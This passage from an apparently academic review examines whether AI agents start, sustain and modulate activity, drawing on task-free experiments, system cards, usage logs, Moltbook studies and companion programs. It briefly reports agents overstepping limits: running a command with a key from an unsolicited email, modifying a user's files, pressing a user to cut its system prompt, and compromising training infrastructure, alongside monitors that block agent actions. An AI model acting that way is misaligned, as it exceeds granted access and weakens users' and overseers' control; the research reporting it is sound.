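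The agent followed detailed instructions reliably and did very well on the tasks it had set itself. When a user asked what the next query would be, it found the program's main file, read the list of queries stored there and gave the right answer. But it failed on vague requests, sometimes because it gave up too early. It could answer questions about "the agent" in the code but failed when the same questions were about itself, apparently because it did not connect the code in the folder with itself.

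The model was much worse at choosing tasks than at solving them. It did not explore the folder unless the prompt encouraged it to, and when it did, it often got stuck reading the same files. When it ran without a user, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to how common such exercises are in training data. Sometimes the model forgot to record that it had finished a task, so it set itself the same task again in the next run. Asking it to store the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most varied results.

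As in Szeider's study, the scaffold required the agent to have a task, so having one is not evidence that the agent started the activity itself. Sustaining the activity depended on notes that the model often failed to write. The failure most relevant to asymmetry came when a user asked for more novelty. The tasks changed in the next run, but the model did not save the request, and its effect then disappeared. The agent had the means to save it, and doing so would have changed how long the request could influence the agent, which is a condition of the coupling between agent and user.

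These observations are qualitative, cover one small model and include no success rates. They are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how today's models behave. Nachkov and colleagues expect that developers could train models to choose tasks and manage memory, much as they already train them to solve problems.

### Changing the opening instruction

Nachkov and colleagues noticed how much depended on the prompt but did not measure it. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) measured it in *Read and Ignore*. They built four folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's staffing plan. Each folder contained open issues, for example a review awaiting a decision, and the correct resolution of each issue could be checked in the files. Only the agent's own writing could change a folder, so no new event could explain what the agent did.

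Ten models could list, read and write files, run simple code, and end the run. The experiment consisted of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each. Three of the prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want," "Explore the environment and decide what to do," and "You have no assigned task." A fourth was a request for a short summary of the files.

With the open-ended prompts, the models read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they wrote no file and continued until they reached the limit. With the explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs, though they read the records in only half. An additional prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," made little difference. Nine models that received both this prompt and the open-ended ones produced something in 19% of runs with this prompt and 17% of the open-ended runs.

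Whether most of these models made something therefore depended heavily on whether somebody asked for it. This supports Barandiaran and Almendros's view as far as starting is concerned. But Kozachek and Srivastava classify a run as idle if it reaches the limit without producing a file, and the model can still be active in such a run. Its output determines which files it opens, which is a candidate for modulation, as it was in the repair of the login code, even if the run produces nothing useful. The case is weaker when the model reopens a file, because there is nothing new to find in a static folder, and 27.3% of all turns consisted of such re-reading.

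How active a model looks also depends on the actions available to it. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no tool for requesting one. With Szeider's message tool, the same model might have sent the operator a question in some of these runs and would then have looked more active.

Rewording the prompts changed the rates but not the kind of result. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, produced output in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the folder, but every file it wrote was empty or generic. In the education folder, Qwen2.5-7B responded that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all with another. Reported rates of how often a model acts without a task therefore partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

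Most of the ten models were small or already old, which limits what the low rates show about the best models of late 2026. The newest Claude model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on at least one open issue in 87% of its runs with the "have a look" prompt, while no other model exceeded 20%. In 35% of those runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. Such errors matter to a hospital, but they don't count against the model being a source of activity.

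### Two copies of a model in conversation

Another way to remove the user is to connect two copies of a model and let each reply to the other. Anthropic reported doing this in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model. The conversations opened with phrases such as "You have complete freedom." In 90 to 100% of them, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that a system settles into from many different starting points.

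This shows that the opening explains little about where such a conversation goes. Convergence fits Barandiaran and Almendros's comparison of a model to a rolling ball rather well, because a ball released anywhere on a hillside may also end up in the same valley. It is therefore not evidence that anything has modulated the interaction. There is also no asymmetry between two copies of the same model, since each is the other's environment.

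In automated tests also described in the system card, Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role but still entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. Because its instructions were to do something else, it is more plausible that the change of course came from the model. Anthropic also ran conversations that either copy could end. These ended after about seven turns, typically with thanks and a natural conclusion, before the spiritual phase began. The program had kept the other conversations going, so the most famous behaviour in these experiments depended on the copies having no way to leave. The shorter conversations are evidence that a model will halt an interaction if it can.

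The attractors also change from one model to the next. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those from the 4.5 generation onwards. 57% of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not finish, which was because the program ran the models for 30 turns.

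Models from other companies settle into different states. According to the forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 tend to start building things, much as GPT-5 did in Szeider's runs. In one exchange they repeatedly refined a "Growth Contract", a plan for somebody's career, and asked each other for personal details that neither had, as if there were a user.

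Pairs of different models can get stuck too. Another post, *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*, describes Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 building on each other's jokes about the cosmos in increasingly ornate language. Anthropic similarly observes that some conversations between copies of its own models begin with a small task the copies invented, but this structure fades within a few turns, and what follows has no apparent purpose. So without an outside objective, these models readily start something but are much worse at sustaining it. Szeider's project runs lasted longer, perhaps because the model wrote notes for itself instead of messages to a partner.

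### Acting or speaking unasked

Proactivity benchmarks test whether a model acts at the right moment without being asked. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) requires such an act to introduce something that the instructions did not already imply, such as a new subgoal or a new time to act. The system must have had an alternative, such as staying silent, and must have chosen the act based on beliefs about the user's aims, the situation and the consequences. The act must also aim partly at a benefit that the user would endorse. By this definition, a timer that the user set in advance starts an interaction but makes no proactive decision.

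The first two requirements are close to asymmetry, but the last is a norm, and the benchmarks depend on it. *ProactBench* (2026) puts a model through ten-turn conversations that contain openings for unrequested help. To pass the harder tests, the model has to raise an implication that the user has not stated. A question about something the user has already mentioned counts as "reactive clarification" and does not pass. Asking which Georgia the user means would probably count as reactive, but it changes how the user's next word affects the conversation, so a model could modulate every exchange and still fail the benchmark repeatedly.

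Conversely, a model that perfectly predicts what a user wants next adapts very closely to that user, who may remain the source of nearly everything that happens. *Act2Intention* (2026) tests whether models can make such predictions from someone's recent actions, using 72,511 intentions and over 700,000 actions in 52 phone apps. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) tests voice assistants on 1,182 samples across four tasks. In two of these, the user has already specified the topic or sound that should trigger the assistant, so it works rather like an alarm. The other two require more of the model, which must infer an unspoken intention or interrupt when someone contradicts their own digital records.

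Kozachek and Srivastava's folders make it possible to measure noticing a problem separately from acting on it. The nine models they compared mentioned at least one open issue in 72% of open-ended runs but worked on one in only 4.3%. With the "have a look" prompt, the figures were 59% and 3.1%. Failure to notice the issues was therefore not the main reason the models left them alone.

Newer benchmarks have more responsive environments. *HALO* (2026) describes two of them. PARE-Bench has apps that keep track of their own state and a simulated user who takes part, and in π-Bench the user's hidden intentions extend over several sessions. These environments are better for studying asymmetry than a fixed recording, because the model's actions can change what happens to it later. Researchers would have to measure that change separately, since a helpfulness score does not measure it.

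### Controls that would separate the explanations

An agent without a task may be active because its prompt and scaffold keep it going, or because the system itself changes how its environment affects it. Four changes to the experiments would help distinguish these two explanations.

| Change to the experiment | Expected if the prompt and scaffold drive the activity | Expected if the system modulates its interactions |
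|---|---|---|
| Reword or remove the opening instruction | The activity changes or stops with the wording | Much the same kind of activity continues |
| Run the model more or less often | The number of actions rises and falls with the number of runs | The number of actions follows what the system has found |
| Let the agent set its own schedule | The intervals are constant or arbitrary | The intervals depend on its work and change what can reach it |
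| Change the environment during a run | The system responds by the same rule as before | The system alters how later events can affect it |

Researchers have made the most progress with the first. Kozachek and Srivastava compared several instructions, and Anthropic varied the wording of its openings, but neither removed the instruction altogether. An easy and informative experiment would be to repeat Szeider's runs without the sentences that tell the model to originate activity. No condition would be perfectly neutral, because even a blank prompt would leave the tool descriptions and the effects of training.

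Suppose an agent runs 24 times a day and messages its owner after one run in eight, which makes three messages a day. If someone doubles the number of runs and the agent sends six messages about the same quiet inbox, the schedule is driving them. If it still sends three, the messages depend on something other than the number of runs. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began because the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent had no explicit task and chose its work from built-in routines, but one session with one trigger can't show what the trigger contributed.

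*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the third. The researchers ran six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks, with internet access and a limited budget for running the models. They cite the 2009 conditions and ask whether such agents can become candidates for artificial life. At first, a five-minute timer woke an agent dozens of times a night and used up most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents change it, but did not compare this with a fixed schedule. A second copy of an agent could be woken at the times the first had chosen, regardless of what the second was doing. Both would then run equally often, but only the first would run at times that depended on its own work.

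OpenLife also shows why the controls need to be separate. The share of "spontaneous" messages on the agents' chat server rose steeply after late April. Around then, the researchers told the agents that they were artificial life and removed default instructions that denied them independent goals and encouraged silence. Masumori and colleagues admit they cannot cleanly separate the effect of this new description from anything that emerged by itself. Their measure is also loose, because it counts a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, even when a timer had just run the model.

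The fourth control matters most for the 2009 definition and is the least developed. Kozachek and Srivastava's folders were static, and Peng and colleagues varied only recordings, which could not respond to the speech models. A good experiment would need both a planned disturbance and an environment that the agent can affect.

In an unplanned episode in OpenLife, an agent accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. After this and similar incidents, the agents began recording a trust level for each contact in their memory. If those notes work as described, they change how much a later message from the same person can affect the agent, which is what equation 3 requires. To test this, a researcher could send a suspicious message to half of a set of identical agents, then send all of them the same harmless request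 from that address. If the two halves responded differently, the researcher could delete the notes to see whether they caused the difference.

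## What deployed agents start, continue and stop by themselves

People who study agents in everyday use can observe hundreds of thousands of sessions of real work, but they can rarely experiment by deleting an agent's notes or changing its timer. The companies that sell the agents hold most of this data, which covers how long agents keep going much better than what makes them start.

### How long agents work between human inputs

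Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude. For Claude Code, it measures the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until Claude finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled.

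The figure rose smoothly across model releases. It should have jumped with each one if better models were the whole explanation. Anthropic suspects that users also came to trust the product and gave it more ambitious tasks. Turn length therefore depends a good deal on the user, so a short turn is poor evidence that a model couldn't have sustained a longer one.

Elapsed time can also exaggerate how much a model does. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which Claude Code agents built eleven features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, or just under four hours. The rest was idle time and tool calls, such as builds and tests. A manager agent took each feature in turn, starting a new agent, approving its plan and merging the result. A model therefore began each stage, but it followed a procedure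 Blahunka had set.

According to Anthropic, users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users also let Claude run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, while newer users did so in roughly 20%. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong.

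Claude also stops by itself. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Of Claude's stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to seek approval. Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

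These stops matter more for asymmetry than the length of a turn. A question changes what the user's next word will do, as when a chatbot asked which Georgia the user meant. A request for credentials goes further, because if the user agrees, the model can affect files or services it couldn't reach before. However, Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and some features of Claude Code encourage it to consult the user. Claude also sorted the reasons for these stops, so the percentages are approximate.

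Some models in Kozachek and Srivastava's task-free experiment wrote that they needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one. In Claude Code, the same tendency leads the model to ask the user a question, and that question changes the rest of the session.

### Who makes the decisions during a run

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed them to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

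Execution decisions are more likely than planning decisions to involve modulation, because they include which files the model opens. The user set the plan, but that doesn't matter for the 2009 condition.

Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. This difference is consistent with longer runs meaning more independence, but a long run may simply result from a good instruction, since prompts from experts in the subject, who are best able to direct the work, led to about twelve actions and prompts from novices to only five.

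The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program runs Claude Code without a person in the session. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity, and it is probably where triggers and decisions depend least on the user.

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which points out that the mix of tasks changed over the same period. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

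These results are impressive for sustaining an activity, but they don't measure whether agents can start one, because the researchers gave them all their tasks. An earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

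Deployed agents are therefore almost the opposite of the models in the task-free experiments. Those models readily started an activity when a prompt told them to do as they liked, but they often repeated themselves or drifted. Deployed agents can work for hours on an assigned task. The environment probably helps them continue, since a failing test gives the model something new to respond to after every change.

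### Agents started by other agents

The Rundown AI reports that by October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. Nobody could start and follow that much work one step at a time, and part of it comes from agents that other agents have launched.

*Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) reports that in the first week of November, 57% of one company's spending on Claude went on turns triggered by a message from another agent, and about 20% on turns that a person started. The turns triggered by agents were expensive because their contexts were long, with a median of about 500,000 tokens, so their share of all turns could be considerably smaller.

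The immediate trigger can also be misleading, because a high percentage of agent-triggered turns may show only that somebody has divided the work among many agents. Suppose a person asks a manager agent for a report. The manager sends a message to each of five helpers, and each helper sends one reply that runs the manager again. Agents triggered ten of these eleven turns, or 91%. If the manager did all the work itself in a single turn, the share would be zero, although the person made the same request.

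### Posting on a timer

When no person is present, it is easy to mistake what an agent was set up to do for something it started itself. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million tool calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, where a low score meant following explicit human instructions. Status checks that ran on a heartbeat timer were among the highest-scoring groups, averaging 8.0, even though a person had set them up before they ran without further instructions.

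The same problem affects research on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. People had already decided much of how and when many agents there would act, whereas Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes always-on agents as "deciding how and when to act". According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write configuration files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality, posting rules and ways of engaging with others. Owners vary widely in how closely they direct their agents.

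*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a study that left its agents little choice about when to act or what to do next. A scheduler ran each agent every 20 minutes, which produced about 400 sessions per agent in a week. Every session followed the same seven steps, which the agent was instructed to complete in order, starting with checking notifications and replying to comments. When a session failed because of a server limit, the researchers restarted it by hand. An agent that posts hundreds of times under these conditions starts very little by itself, though what it writes may still shape a discussion.

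In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish what agents did on their own from what their owners prompted. The study covers 226,938 posts from the network's first two weeks, when the instruction file set a minimum of four hours between an agent's visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that occasional prompts from its owner would make those intervals less regular. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap.

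| Ratio | Li's interpretation | Share of 9,838 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

An agent that posts selectively would do badly on this test. If an agent visits every four hours, nobody interferes, and it posts on each visit with probability q, the ratio is √(1 − q). If it posts on half its visits, the ratio is about 0.71, so its origin counts as unclear. To count as autonomous, it has to post on more than three visits in four. If its chance of posting also varies with what it finds in the feed, the ratio can exceed 1, and Li would classify it as human-influenced.

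Regular posting is, if anything, evidence against an account meeting the asymmetry condition, because the most regular accounts depend most on a clock for their timing, and a clock is an isolated mechanism. An agent that chose when to return based on what it had just read would probably post irregularly. The 15.3% figure is better understood as an estimate of the share of accounts that kept to a timer.

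Li checks the method mainly against a shutdown that followed a security breach. The network reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that people were operating them. But elsewhere Li writes that the regular agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the owners returned, which contradicts the claim that owners had to reconnect them. If the reset did apply to every agent, even the most regular one could not post until a person reconnected it.

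Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans. None began with an account that posted at clearly regular intervals, but the problems with the measure make this weak evidence that people wrote or requested the first posts. The evidence is stronger for "my human", a phrase that agents used for their owners, because it doesn't depend on timing. The phrase appeared in Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

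The agents also rarely sustained exchanges with one another. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in typical human networks. Of 629 accounts that Li classified as autonomous early on, 474 posted nothing in the later period. Li suggests that people set up many of these accounts as experiments and then abandoned them.

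### Companions that write first

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) found a clearer division between starting an activity and choosing its course. They read the code of twelve open-source programs for AI companions and assistants, without running them, and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. In the programs, code gives the model an occasion to act, such as when a timer goes off or after a long silence, and the model determines what to do.

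Developers' choices strongly affect whether an agent sends an unrequested message. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, the program runs the model after a period of silence and sends its output to the user's phone unless the output contains a special marker for no action. In the prompt for a companion named Miru, a long silence is a reason to send a light greeting. GAIA, an assistant, acts unasked only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks. The same model could therefore send many unrequested messages in one program and few in another, so counting them would mostly measure the difference between the programs.

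One of the interviewees drew much the same distinction. She had once mentioned a school she regretted not attending, and after a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked. She knew that a program had woken it, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". We don't have to accept the words "wanted" and "decided" to see her point. The timer explains why the model ran at that hour, but not why it looked up that school. The earlier conversation partly explains the search, so the user is also one of its sources.

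Some interviewees also gave their companions chances to pursue their own activities. One created a file for her companion's wishes, but the companion rarely revisited it. The woman with the scheduled wake-ups went to considerable trouble to connect an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals, but it used the account only a few times. These two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the task-free experiments, in which most models did little when given an open opportunity.

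### Changing the terms of an interaction

Feng and colleagues' reading of the code also shows which activities could modulate later ones. The dylan-heartbeat add-on writes diary entries about the times when it sent nothing, but they found no code that returns those entries to the model, so the diary can't affect what the companion does next. Another companion, pulse, saves a short note after each heartbeat, even if the model's output was to rest, and includes it in later heartbeats. Its output on an afternoon without messages can therefore change how it responds to a message that evening.

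Programs also differ in how they respond when a user refuses an offer. If someone declines a game suggested by the companion N.E.K.O, a fixed rule makes the program wait longer before the next invitation. In the assistant Leon, a model judges whether the user's reply was a refusal, and if so, the program makes similar suggestions less often. Both programs change a condition of the interaction by changing how soon they may approach the user again, but the user's refusal is a large part of the cause. N.E.K.O's rule resembles the circuit that turns up a heater, while Leon's response depends on how a model interprets the conversation.

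The interviewees also changed their companions' instructions and permissions, sometimes because of what a companion had written. One deleted much of her system prompt after her companion called it too controlling and strongly suggested the change. The model's output thus led her to change the instructions that shaped its later output, but only because she agreed. Another restricted her companion to reading files after she found that it had modified files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection.

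It is harder to say how often agents do things that nobody requested. In August 2026, a system that checks the actions of agents working inside Anthropic blocked roughly one in every 47,000 decisions, out of more than a billion, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Separate monitoring of completed work flagged one or two activities in every thousand for further review. Neither figure measures how often agents act unasked, because the monitors are meant to detect danger. They may block something that a user asked for and allow a harmless initiative, such as tidying a file that nobody mentioned.

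A few serious incidents are better documented. In one, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure in July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised it. Such cases show that agents can get past limits people have set, but we can't infer from them how often agents change the terms of ordinary work.

### What the logs leave open

A good log records when a model ran, what triggered it, which tools it called and when a person interrupted. This is enough to correct many mistaken impressions, such as that an agent posted spontaneously when a scheduler had run it every 20 minutes. Public posts are much less informative. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another early study of Moltbook, concludes that the posts aren't enough to determine how much came from human prompting and how much from the agents. Even a developer may see only part of the chain of events. Anthropic, for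 example, can't reliably link separate requests from other companies' software into sessions, or tell whether a person reviews the results later.

Even with a complete log, we couldn't tell where a disposition came from. If a companion sends a greeting after two days of silence, the cause might be a line in its prompt, a habit from training or something in its notes. Feng and colleagues could find the relevant line for Miru because its code is public, but nobody can look up a habit in a model's weights that way. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly construct the autonomy agents exercise in practice. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much each contributes.

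For the 2009 condition, where a disposition came from matters less than whether the change depends on the system's state, but a log of one run can't establish that either. Suppose the log shows that after a build failed, an agent began checking it every minute. The agent may have responded to the failure, or it may check every minute after any event. Comparing many runs would help, but users with failing builds probably also write different prompts, which could explain the checking. Separating these explanations would take a controlled experiment on copies of the same agent.
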